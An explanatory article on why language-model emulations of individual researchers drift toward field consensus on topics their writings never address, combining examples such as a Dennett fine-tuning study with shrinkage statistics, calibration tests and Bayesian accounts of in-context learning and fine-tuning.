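# Regression to consensus in language-model emulations of individual researchers

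## Emulating a researcher from their writings

An emulation of a researcher is a language model set up to answer questions as that researcher would. It draws on the researcher's corpus, which is everything the person has written or said that the builder can obtain, including papers, blog posts, talks, interview transcripts and sometimes private letters. Eventually a user asks about something the researcher never discussed, and the model still produces an answer, usually based on what it learned in training about people in general or about the field. Regression to consensus is the resulting shift in the emulation's answers to such questions toward what most people, or most people in the field, think.

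Nearly all the measurements of this drift come from simulations of ordinary survey respondents. Conclusions about researchers are mostly inferences from that neighbouring case.

### How builders make an emulation

Developers build a modern language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts well what comes next in a document. To predict human text well, the model needs some representation of the people who write it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a language model can continue plausibly only if it has something like a model of Obama. According to the paper, a pretrained model can simulate a vast range of people and characters, real and fictional.

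Post-training then turns this text predictor into a chat assistant. Developers run dialogues between a user and an assistant through the model and adjust its weights again to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe the outcome as one refined character, the Assistant, which the model plays by default. They call this description a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is. Most builders of emulations therefore start from a model that already has its own character and manners.

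There are two main ways to add the person. The simpler is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The builder puts all or part of the corpus before the question, with an instruction to answer as its author. Alexey Turchin built a replica of himself this way in 2024 and described it in *Sideloading*. His prompt begins with about thirty rules for playing the role, followed by some 300,000 tokens of facts about him (a token is a word or part of one), some 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from fifteen years of diaries, and a file of chat logs for style. After about a month's work, he estimated that the replica got 70% of facts about his life right and 20% of what he calls his "vibe". His estimate for brilliant insights beyond the material was near zero. These are one enthusiast's ratings of his own replica, but it did best, as one would expect, where the files contained the answers.

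A corpus is often too large for a model to take in at once. Builders then add retrieval, in which software searches the corpus for passages that resemble the question and puts only those in the prompt. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system for emulating individual scientists, uses an elaborate version. Its software cuts a scientist's publications into passages and indexes them by both meaning and exact wording. It also summarizes how the scientist's thinking changed between periods and maps their main concepts and habits of reasoning. When a question arrives, the software loads the map, looks for the relevant period, fetches the best-matching passages and gives all of this to the model. Because this kind of search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, it returns the closest ones even if the scientist never wrote about the subject, unless the builder has set a cut-off.

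Fine-tuning, the heavier method, trains the model further on the corpus. This changes its weights, but the model still uses its general knowledge from pretraining (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, who gave them his digital archive. They converted 15 books and 269 articles into about three million tokens and in March 2022 ran them four times through GPT-3, which was then a plain text predictor. They then asked the model ten questions that Dennett had already answered for them in writing. For each question, 25 experts on his work saw his answer and four by the model, and tried to pick out his. The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time, but they were right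 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A plagiarism checker flagged none of the model's answers as similar to the training corpus, so copying does not explain the result.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model's output as a compromise between the model's default weightings and the structure of the new corpus. Dennett's corpus was about two million words, and GPT-3 had already trained on hundreds of billions, so even a very prolific philosopher supplied roughly a hundred-thousandth of the text, or less.

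Other builders choose their training data more carefully. *Beyond Profile* (2025) turned one writer's essays into multiple-choice questions, questions about the writer's arguments, and sentences to rewrite in the writer's style. It required the questions and answers to stay within the source essay. This keeps invented opinions out of the training data, but it also means that the model never faces a question in these exercises that the writer left open.

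People who have tried to copy themselves disagree about how well prompting works. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) reports in *Guardian Angels* that chatbots imitate him badly even with 100,000 tokens in the prompt, and that GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to have a better grasp of "Gwern" than GPT-5.5 Pro had in 2026. He blames post-training, which he thinks fixes the assistant's personality too firmly for a prompt to displace it. He proposes a model whose weights keep changing as its user corrects it. Turchin used a prompt without fine-tuning and was much happier with the result, though he too rated its original insight near zero.

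### Proposals to copy alignment researchers

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Few people have a record of original work in the field, but an emulation of one of them can run at any hour and in as many copies as its owner can pay for. Several proposals on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal discussion, start from this contrast.

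An early version of this idea, from when ChatGPT was new, treats mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a human mind into a computer, as the ideal. If one could upload the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and run thousands of sped-up copies, they might solve alignment in years or even months. Since nobody can do that, the proposal suggests collecting everything a person ever wrote, fine-tuning the best available language model on it, and repeating this whenever a better model comes out. Users could then ask the replica how to get around a set of confinement measures, or how a newcomer's solution to alignment would fail.

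The trial prompt that went with this plan described something closer to a school of thought than an individual. It told ChatGPT to be the world's top expert in alignment, someone who thinks that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right about the danger. One reader suggested a more demanding standard, in which the emulation and the researcher answer the same questions and the researcher rates how good a substitute the model is.

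A later post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, treats the technical problem as largely solved. Its author writes that a top model given the person's writings and a clever prompt "starts thinking like the person". He imagines teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, and a digital Yudkowsky running millions of tests against each new AI model. Because he thinks little time is left, he suggests this may be the only way to get alignment done before machines reach human-level general intelligence.

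In the comments on the post, he described a replica he runs of himself. A script splits its 8-megabyte text corpus into pieces that fit in the million-token context window of Google's Gemini 2.5, then assembles a single answer. He uses the replica to generate and criticise ideas, moderate a group chat and prepare data, and he finds that its answers sometimes reflect non-trivial aspects of his mind. He didn't expect genius-level insights from such a system in 2025, but he thought a digital Yudkowsky would already be useful for routine work such as evaluating models.

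Others in the thread doubted even this. One commenter often has a model comment on his drafts as Yudkowsky, but finds that its comments lack the "extreme unique insight" he often gets from the real Yudkowsky. He thinks a really good model might need more data on Yudkowsky's internal stream of thought, perhaps a thousand unedited pages, which only Yudkowsky could supply. Another objected that a model fine-tuned to sound like a particular person still has the ordinary faults of language models, including making things up.

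Private material does not obviously close the gap between an emulation and the person. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* used 2,000 pages of the late Kiriluk's private communications and 1,300 pages of his scientific publications, along with memories and recordings from his mother. This came to about three million tokens, roughly the same as Dennett's published work, but the instruction to play Kiriluk still needed many corrections.

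The proposals all require the emulation to work on problems that the original researcher never faced. A digital Yudkowsky that interrogates next year's model would have to write new sentences about evidence Yudkowsky never saw, so whether the plans succeed depends on what an emulation does beyond its corpus.

### Answered, inferable and silent questions

Joan Marwick, an invented researcher, has published for fifteen years on interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. Her corpus consists of forty papers, a blog and a dozen recorded talks. She disagrees with most of her colleagues on several points, which is the main reason anyone would want an emulation of her. She has never publicly discussed compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs, and only her friends have heard her opinions on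 it.

Marwick has already answered some of the questions that a user might ask her emulation. For example, she argues at length in three papers that the reasoning a model writes out is not good evidence of how it reached its conclusion. If a user asks about this, the emulation only has to find and restate what she wrote.

Other questions can be answered by inference. Suppose another group has published a method for detecting deception from a network's internal activity, and Marwick has not commented on it. She has insisted for years that a claim about a network's internals counts for little until someone alters those internals and the behaviour changes as predicted. The group ran no such experiment. A careful reader of Marwick would predict that she will be unimpressed, and would probably be right.

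A silent topic is a question on which the corpus contains no statement by the person. For example, Marwick's papers do not discuss whether governments should require a licence for training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and her general temperament does not settle the question either. A competent mimic could argue either side in her style. Her strictness about evidence might lead her to doubt that computing power is a good measure of danger, but it might equally lead her to favour licences, on the ground that nobody can yet inspect a network well enough to do without them.

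Even people find it hard to say which facts about a person will influence their answer to a question. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied an everyday version of this problem, using 300 questions that characters in three American sitcoms asked one another. Annotators received the dialogue and the answerer's age, gender and relationship to the questioner, then listed the missing facts most likely to influence the answer. The final lists held about 3.5 facts per question, with a maximum of five. On average, only 59% of the facts one annotator listed matched those the others listed. Su and colleagues also point out that a simulation can work accurately from partial information about someone and still arrive at the opposite of the person's real answer, and that even abundant material may not contain the fact that matters. Forty papers on interpretability, for example,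 may not contain the facts needed to predict Marwick's view on chips.

An emulation normally answers all three kinds of question in the same confident voice. Every page Marwick has written shows how she writes, so the model can imitate her style on any subject. Her opinions on one subject don't carry over to others in the same way. The emulation's answers on interpretability and licensing will both begin "I think" and have her short sentences and her impatience with loose evidence, so readers can't tell from the text that the interpretability answer restates three papers and the licensing answer restates none.

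Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from likeness to human beings in general. A system can be very humanlike while resembling no one in particular, and survey evidence suggests that this is common. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the answers of digital twins, which are emulations of real individuals, correlate with those individuals' own answers at only about 0.20 on average. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) likewise reports answers that follow from a few cues about a person and align weakly with that person.

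The Dennett experiment shows that a fluent answer can badly mislead someone who does not know the original. When asked about consciousness, the model replied in the first person that consciousness was one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. Dennett experts rated this answer 1.20 on a five-point scale for how much it resembled what Dennett might say, one of the two lowest ratings among the forty machine answers. Ordinary participants, who rated whether a real philosopher might say it, gave it 3.59, higher than the average of 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers. The experts could compare this answer with Dennett's extensive writing on consciousness, but they would have had much less to check against on a topic he had not written about.

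Sometimes only the emulated researcher can catch an error. Turchin's replica once wrote that he had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s, which was plausible given his interests but false. A user also can't rely on asking the emulation whether it is guessing. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), two models simulated people who, according to their instructions, had never heard of a certain real item. The simulated people denied knowing the item in all 96 trials on each model, but their ratings of such items still reflected the models' own knowledge.

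## How far a best guess should move toward the average

An emulation of Marwick may be working properly when it gives a fairly ordinary opinion on licensing. With little evidence about a person's view, the best guess is close to the average view. Statisticians call moving an estimate toward a group average "shrinkage", and in simple cases they can calculate exactly how far it should move. That calculation gives a standard for judging an emulation's answers, however the language model produces them.

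### A topic the person has written about

Let topic A be how much to distrust the reasoning that a model writes out. Suppose opinions on it lie on a numerical scale with the field consensus at zero, and call a researcher's position on that scale her deviation. Suppose also that deviations across the field follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance t². The standard deviation, t, is roughly the typical distance from consensus.

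A reader of the corpus sees only statements, each an imperfect guide to its author's settled view. The author may have exaggerated for one audience, or the reader may have misjudged her. The calculation treats these errors as independent, with variance s² for each statement, so the average of n statements has error variance s²/n.

The estimate will be some fraction w of the average deviation in her statements. A small w throws away real information about her. On average across researchers, losing the remaining 1 − w of the true deviation adds (1 − w)²t² to the squared error. A large w lets in the errors in the statements, which add w²s²/n. The sum of the two is smallest when

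w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

If everything is normally distributed, no other rule has a lower average squared error. The fraction approaches 1 as statements accumulate. It falls when the statements are noisy, and when researchers barely differ from one another, because then a statement that looks unusual is probably noise. According to the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, when t² equals the error variance, the best estimate keeps half of the observed deviation and has half the expected squared error of the raw observation.

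Suppose that t = s = 1 and that Marwick has made four statements on topic A, which lie 2.0 from consensus on average. Then w = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and the best estimate of her deviation is 1.6. The remaining variance is t²(1 − w) = 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the builder can be confident that she is heterodox on this topic. Forty independent statements with the same average would raise the estimate to 1.95, but forty papers that repeat one argument carry less information than forty independent statements.

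### A topic the person never discussed

Marwick's corpus contains nothing on topic B, licensing. Let deviations on B also have a standard deviation of 1 across the field, and let their correlation with deviations on A be rho. If rho is 1, a researcher's view on A determines her view on B, and if rho is 0, her view on A doesn't help predict it. The best estimate on B is rho times the best estimate on A.

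Suppose that rho is 0.3, meaning that researchers who distrust written-out reasoning are slightly more likely than others to oppose licences. (This number is invented. Measuring it would require the views of many researchers on both topics.) The best estimate for Marwick on licensing is then 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. Although her statements about written-out reasoning put her two standard deviations from her colleagues, the best guess puts her less than half a standard deviation from them on licensing.

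The uncertainty hardly moves. The variance that remains on B is 1 − rho²w, which here is 1 − 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.928, a standard deviation of 0.96. Before anyone had read a word of Marwick, it was 1. More writing on A can only bring w closer to 1, so the standard deviation on B can never fall below

√(1 − rho²)

which for rho = 0.3 is about 0.95. Marwick could publish on interpretability for another fifty years without getting it lower. To halve the original uncertainty with writing on A alone, rho would have to be about 0.87.

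Writing on additional topics helps more, but how much depends on how the topics relate to one another. Suppose a builder knows Marwick's exact views on ten topics, each of which correlates at 0.3 with licensing. If the ten also correlate at 0.3 with one another, they largely repeat the same information, and the standard deviation on licensing falls only to 0.87. Even an unlimited number of such topics would bring it only to 0.84. If the ten are unrelated to one another, the standard deviation falls to 0.32. An interviewer with time for only a few questions can use the same arithmetic to choose the questions that would reduce the variance most.

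### Why the group gains and outliers can lose

The formula for w depends on t², the real variance between people, which a builder usually doesn't know. But a builder with data on several people can use those data to estimate how much to shrink. The mathematics behind this surprised statisticians in the 1950s because it showed that the obvious method was not the best one.

The obvious method is to take each person's observed average at face value. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered several unknown quantities, each with one normally distributed observation of the same variance. He proved that with three or more of them, some other estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations, whatever the true values are. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for such an estimator.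 When the error variance is 1, it multiplies every observation by

1 − (p − 2)/S

where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared observations. If the true values are all zero, the expected total error is 2, compared with p for the raw observations. As the true values move away from zero it rises gradually toward p but never gets there.

This works because noise spreads the observations out. With error variance 1, the squares of N observations add up, on average, to N more than the squares of the true values, so the observations as a group are too far from the centre. The size of S shows how much of the spread is likely to be real. If S is about what noise alone would produce, the formula moves the observations a long way toward the centre, and if S is much larger, it barely changes them. The proof doesn't assume that the true values follow a bell curve, but it guarantees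 a smaller error only for the group as a whole, not for any one member.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested the estimator on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of his attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. After a transformation that equalises the error variances, the estimator kept only about 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer than the raw one for 15 of the 18 players.

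Efron and Morris deliberately included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente. He began the season at .400, the method shrank this to .290, and he then hit .346, so the raw and shrunken figures missed by almost the same amount. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* reports a simulation that replayed the start of the season 1,000 times, with 90 attempts per player, taking each man's later average as his true ability. Shrinkage cut the total mean squared error from 0.0384 to 0.0235, but it raised the error for four players, the two best and the two worst. Clemente's typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077, and all 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were too low.

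The same thing happens in the Marwick example. For a researcher whose true deviation on topic A is d, the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04d² + 0.16, while the raw average has 0.25. The two are equal at d = 1.5. About 13% of researchers lie further from consensus than that, and shrinkage makes their estimates worse on average. At d = 3 it doubles the expected error. People who want to emulate a researcher for her unorthodox views may well pick someone from this 13%.

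A builder who sees four statements averaging 2.0 can't tell whether Marwick's real deviation is 2.4 or 1.2, but the average real deviation among researchers with such statements is 1.6. So 1.6 is still the right estimate for her unless the builder has a reason to treat her differently from the rest of the field. The textbook chapter makes this point about Clemente. A baseball fan would have known that he had led the league over the previous several years, and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary hitters.

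Suppose Marwick belongs to a group of known mavericks, whose deviations have a standard deviation of 2 on both topics instead of 1. Her estimate on topic A rises from 1.6 to 1.88, which is close to the raw figure. Her estimate on licensing rises only from 0.48 to 0.56, while the remaining standard deviation roughly doubles, to 1.9. Her reputation as a maverick is a reason to expect a larger disagreement with the field on licensing, but it gives the builder almost no hint of the direction.

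Stein pointed out that reducing the total error must increase the error on some individual components. He worked out a bad case in which one true value is far from zero and all the others are zero. With n quantities, the expected squared error on the unusual one can reach about n/4, compared with 1 for the raw observation. He wrote that for certain purposes this concentration of error "may be intolerable", and suggested splitting very large collections into smaller groups before shrinking.

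Another response, limited translation, shrinks estimates as usual but does not let any estimate move more than a fixed distance from the person's own data. In one version, Efron and Morris capped the movement at 0.68 standard deviations of the observation. This lowered the largest expected squared error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52, again compared with 1 for the raw figure, and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. Clemente's estimate became .351, and he went on to hit .346. An abstract by Efron and Morris describes similar compromises for estimating a single quantity with a known prior, where the usual estimate does badly if the truth is far from the prior's average.

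The cap makes some estimates worse, because some apparent outliers have only been unlucky. Thurman Munson hit .178 at the start of the season and .316 after that. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the cap held it at .218. His error under full shrinkage was already the largest in the group, and the cap increased it from 1.08 to 1.49 on the transformed scale.

Limited translation also requires an observation for the estimate to stay close to. Marwick's statements on written-out reasoning can limit how far a builder shrinks the estimate of her view on that topic toward the average. She has made no statement about licensing, so the builder has no basis for a limit there.

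### Best guesses and random draws

So far the aim has been a single answer as close as possible to the person's own. An emulation could instead pick at random from the answers that the evidence makes plausible. Language models usually generate text by sampling in this way, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Best guesses and random samples have very different statistics, even when both are ideal.

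Let r be the correlation, across people, between the best guesses and the true views. Each true view is the best guess plus a remainder that nobody could have predicted from the corpus. The remainder is uncorrelated with the guess, so the covariance between guesses and true views equals the variance of the guesses. The standard deviation of the guesses is therefore r times that of the true views. In the licensing example, r is rho × √w, or about 0.27. If a builder made the best possible emulation of every researcher in the field from four statements on topic A, the emulations would differ from one another on licensing only about a quarter as much as the researchers do.

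An ideal random draw restores the full spread by adding a remainder of the right size to the best guess, but that remainder is unrelated to the person's actual one. The correlation with the true views therefore drops from r to r², here from 0.27 to 0.07, and the average squared error doubles.

There is also a way to restore the spread without randomness, which is to stretch the best guesses. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a technique called constrained Bayes, for which Louis derived the estimator in 1984. It minimises squared error subject to the condition that the estimates have the same mean and variance as the true values. That makes sense if the question is how many people hold extreme views, although matching only the mean and variance can still misrepresent a lopsided distribution. For one person's view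 on a silent topic, it is a bad idea. These are the figures for licensing in the worked example:

| Way of answering | Answer for Marwick | Spread across researchers | Correlation with true views | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus for everyone | 0 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Best guess | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Best guess, stretched | 1.79 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| Random draw | 0.48, give or take 0.96 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.86 |

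The stretched guesses and the random draws both produce a field that looks realistically diverse, but they are less accurate about individuals than giving everyone the consensus view. The best guess is only slightly more accurate than the consensus, because the corpus contains so little about licensing.

Under-dispersion, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, therefore does not prove that their answers were shrunk too far toward the average for the information available. At the correlation of about 0.20 in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, for example, even ideal best guesses would have only about a fifth of the real spread.

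The effect is more drastic on a yes-or-no question. Suppose that 80% of the field favours licences, and that researchers oppose them if their deviation on the scale is above 0.84. Given Marwick's estimated deviation of 0.48 and the uncertainty around it, the chance that she opposes licences is about 35%. That is well above the 20% chance for a random colleague, but "favour" is still the best single answer. "Oppose" would be the better answer only if a researcher's four statements on topic A averaged more than 3.5 from consensus, which happens for fewer than one researcher in a thousand. So a perfectly informed builder who always gave the most likely answer would produce a nearly unanimous field, although a fifth of the real field opposes licences.

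### Testing for too much shrinkage

A test for excess shrinkage has to compare the predictions with people's true answers. The standard test plots the true answers against the predictions and fits a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the predictions. For ideal best guesses the slope is 1, so when two people's predictions differ by one point, their true answers also differ by one point on average. If an emulation makes everyone's deviation from the average half as large as it should be, the slope is 2, and if it makes every deviation twice as large as it should be, the slope is 0.5.

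The slope also equals the correlation r multiplied by the ratio of the true spread to the predicted spread. Suppose three sets of twins each correlate with their originals at 0.20. If a set's spread is 20% of the true spread, the slope is 1 and the predictions have shrunk toward the average by the right amount. If it is 10%, the slope is 2 and they have shrunk too much. If it is 60%, the slope is 0.33 and they have shrunk too little, even though they vary less than the originals.

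The slope depends on which variable goes on which axis. Regressing predictions on true answers gives a slope of r² even when the predictions are ideal best guesses. When r = 0.20, the slope is 0.04, which an analyst could easily mistake for a severe pull toward consensus.

Animal breeders use this test routinely, because they too predict individuals from limited information. *Validation of single‐step GBLUP genomic predictions from threshold models* treats the slope as a measure of dispersion and reports it separately from accuracy, which is the correlation. In *Comparison between multiple-trait and random regression models for genetic evaluation*, researchers used records of sheep born from 2009 to 2016 to predict those born from 2017 to 2019. For the younger sheep, they used only family information, not the animals' own performance records. An emulation is in a similar position on a silent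 topic. The researchers regressed the animals' actual performance on the predictions and read a slope below 1 as too much variation in the predictions and a slope above 1 as too little. Performance is a noisy measure of an animal's genetic merit, but random noise in the outcome doesn't bias the slope. This also makes the test useful for surveys, because people's answers to the same question vary from one time to the next.

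Medical prediction models often make predictions that are too spread out. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models for COVID-19 patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes from 0.37 to 0.85. On average, the models' low predicted risks were too low and their high ones too high, which is consistent with overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its original data. An emulation could make the same error by giving too much weight to a few striking remarks.

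Applying the test to a language model first requires accounting for the randomness in its answers. Ideal draws have a slope of r², far below 1, even though they come from exactly the right distribution. Averaging repeated answers to the same question raises the slope, but slowly when the corpus contains little relevant information. In the licensing example, the slope is 0.07 for a single draw, 0.44 for the average of ten, and only 0.89 for the average of a hundred.

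Predictions can also be badly calibrated when the slope is exactly 1, as Stevens and Poppe (2020) warn in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*. They found that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration. If an emulation method placed every researcher one point too close to the general public's view, for example, the slope would not change, so a builder also has to compare the average prediction with the average true answer.

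Both checks need true answers, which the corpus by definition lacks for a silent topic. Breeders can partly work around missing answers. The method in *On the ability of the LR method to detect bias* compares predictions from part of the data with later predictions from all of it, and the slope between them should again be 1. A builder could similarly remove everything Marwick wrote on one topic, ask the emulation about it, and compare its answer with what she wrote. The corpus contains nothing by her on licensing, so someone would have to ask her about that.

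## What happens inside the model when the record is silent

A language model predicts text and does not calculate how far to shrink an estimate. To get an answer about licensing, a builder has the model continue from Marwick's papers and a question. The model's fallback depends partly on whether the builder put Marwick's corpus in the prompt or trained the model on it.

### A mixture of possible authors

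Since a pretrained model needs some representation of the people behind its training text, a useful simplification is to treat it as a mixture of possible authors. Each type of author makes some answers more probable than others, and the model's prediction is a weighted average over the types:

P(answer | corpus) = sum over types of P(answer | type) × P(type | corpus)

The weights follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

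P(type | corpus) is proportional to P(type) × P(corpus | type)

Here P(type) is a type's weight before the model processes any of the corpus, and P(corpus | type) measures how well that type fits the corpus.

Suppose only two types of author fit Marwick's papers. Both share her views on interpretability, her standards of evidence and her style, so every sentence in the corpus is equally probable under both. They differ only on licensing, which the first type favours and the second opposes. The first type is nine times as common as the second in the training text, so the prior weights are 90% and 10%.

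Let L be the probability of the whole corpus under either type. After the model has processed the corpus, the weight on the first type is

0.9L / (0.9L + 0.1L) = 0.9

L cancels, so one paper and four hundred papers give the same result. A real corpus would still rule out thousands of types that don't write or argue like Marwick, but it can't change the ratio between two types that fit it equally well.

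The way the model turns probabilities into text can make this worse. If it samples from the mixture, one run in ten opposes licences. If the builder sets it to give the most likely answer, every run favours them. Intermediate settings also shift answers towards the majority. A temperature of 0.5, which is common, squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the minority answer falls from 10% to about 1.2%. A user who asks the same question twenty times might easily take the agreement between runs as a sign that the corpus answers the question.

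Corpora usually contain faint hints, and a few of these can reverse the odds. If four separate passages are each twice as probable under the second type, the odds move from 9 to 1 in favour of licences to 16 to 9 against. Small errors compound in the same way. Suppose the model slightly misjudges Marwick's prose and treats each of 500 passages as 1% more probable under the first type than it is. The odds in favour of licences rise from 9 to 1 to about 1,300 to 1, although she has written nothing on the subject.

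### How well the mixture describes real models

The theoretical case for this picture comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied an idealised model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines how its text unfolds, much as an author type does here. They proved that the model's predictions become as accurate as possible as examples accumulate if the right concept is distinguishable from all the others, meaning that each example carries enough evidence for the right concept to outweigh the oddness of a prompt made of unconnected examples.

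The two types of Marwick fail this condition. Xie and colleagues also show that error still falls in such cases as the examples get longer, because concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar text. But their test question is of the same kind as the examples in the prompt. A question on a topic the record doesn't cover is of a different kind, and two authors who write identically about interpretability can still disagree completely about chips.

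They also trained small models on artificial text with five hidden concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when the prompt came from a concept outside the original five, which is a bad sign for emulating someone whose combination of views appears nowhere in the training data. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although a good statistician would ignore the order of independent examples.

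*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to an emulation. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of someone with an unusual personality, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, saying yes or no to statements. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a further statement in character. With more examples, the model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then suddenly, and then levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts a curve of this shape when evidence builds up against a low prior. The researchers fitted a formula that adds the evidence to the prior on a logarithmic scale, with each further example counting for somewhat less. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's answers on held-out data, including runs where they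 directly altered the model's internal activity. However, every example in the prompt was relevant to the trait being tested, so the result applies less well to topics Marwick didn't cover.

Other researchers deny that in-context learning is Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the learner generates imaginary data before making its prediction, the prediction should stay the same on average, because the learner has learned nothing new. They showed models 50 results from a biased coin and had them generate more. Most models passed over 25 further results, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve.

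These were deliberately simple synthetic tests on models that are now old, but the failure matters for emulations because a chatbot's earlier answers become part of the text it continues from. The share of conversations that end up favouring licences would stay at 90% in an ideal mixture, however long they run, but may drift in a real model because of the model's own sentences.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that models' updates resemble Bayesian ones but give less weight to older evidence, by an amount that varies between models. If this carries over to prose, Marwick's early papers may count for less because they come first in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model jumps from one concept to another instead of averaging over them. *What Bayesian Updating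 Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

Newer models are much better at explicit updating. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and gave models the prior probability of each class, the exact probabilities of every experimental result, and then the results. Models that had to answer immediately did badly. With reasoning switched on, recent open models came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason, but matched the ideal calculation once it could run code.

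Better updating would not help with licensing, though. If the evidence fits both types equally, a perfect calculation leaves priors of 90% and 10% unchanged. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. One is the gap between the model and the best possible predictor, which better training can close. The other is the uncertainty that remains even for the best predictor, which is the same for every model. A longer prompt reduces this uncertainty only if the added text bears on the question. Filbry and colleagues also supplied the priors and probabilities themselves. For a real researcher, the model has to get these from its training, and nobody can easily check them.

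The mixture is therefore a reasonable guide to which way a prompted emulation will lean, but not to the exact probabilities. The argument about licensing depends on only one feature of the mixture, which is that text equally compatible with two views does not shift the model's weight from one to the other.

### Training with a penalty for change

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may not preserve the old probabilities, but one common form preserves them in a predictable way. Developers often post-train chat assistants by giving each reply a numerical reward and adjusting the weights to make high-reward replies more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise training can settle on a few odd replies that happen to score well. Someone building an emulation could do the same and reward answers that match Marwick's known views and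 style.

For a given question, the aim is to choose new probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(new/old) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The number β sets how much divergence costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

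log(new) = log(old) + reward/β + a constant

and therefore

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward/β)

The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and the researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For two answers to the same question, the constant drops out:

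new(oppose)/new(favour) = old(oppose)/old(favour) × exp((reward for oppose − reward for favour)/β)

Marwick's papers give the builder no reason to reward one answer over the other. If both earn the same reward, the last factor is exp(0), which is 1, so a model that favoured licences nine times out of ten before training still does so afterwards, whatever the value of β.

If the rewards do differ, β determines how much the difference matters. Suppose the answer opposing licences earns one more point of reward. With β at 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, which takes it from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the answer becomes almost certain. But training can only multiply the original model's probabilities, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with zero probability in that model can't appear under the penalty. Language models rarely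 give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very unusual opinion may start at one in a million. It would then need a reward advantage of about 14β to become as likely as an answer that started with a probability near one.

The result requires a neutral reward, which is hard to achieve. A reward for sounding like Marwick applies to the whole answer, and a blunt rejection of licences may sound more like her than a measured endorsement. The builder would then unintentionally train the model to oppose licences.

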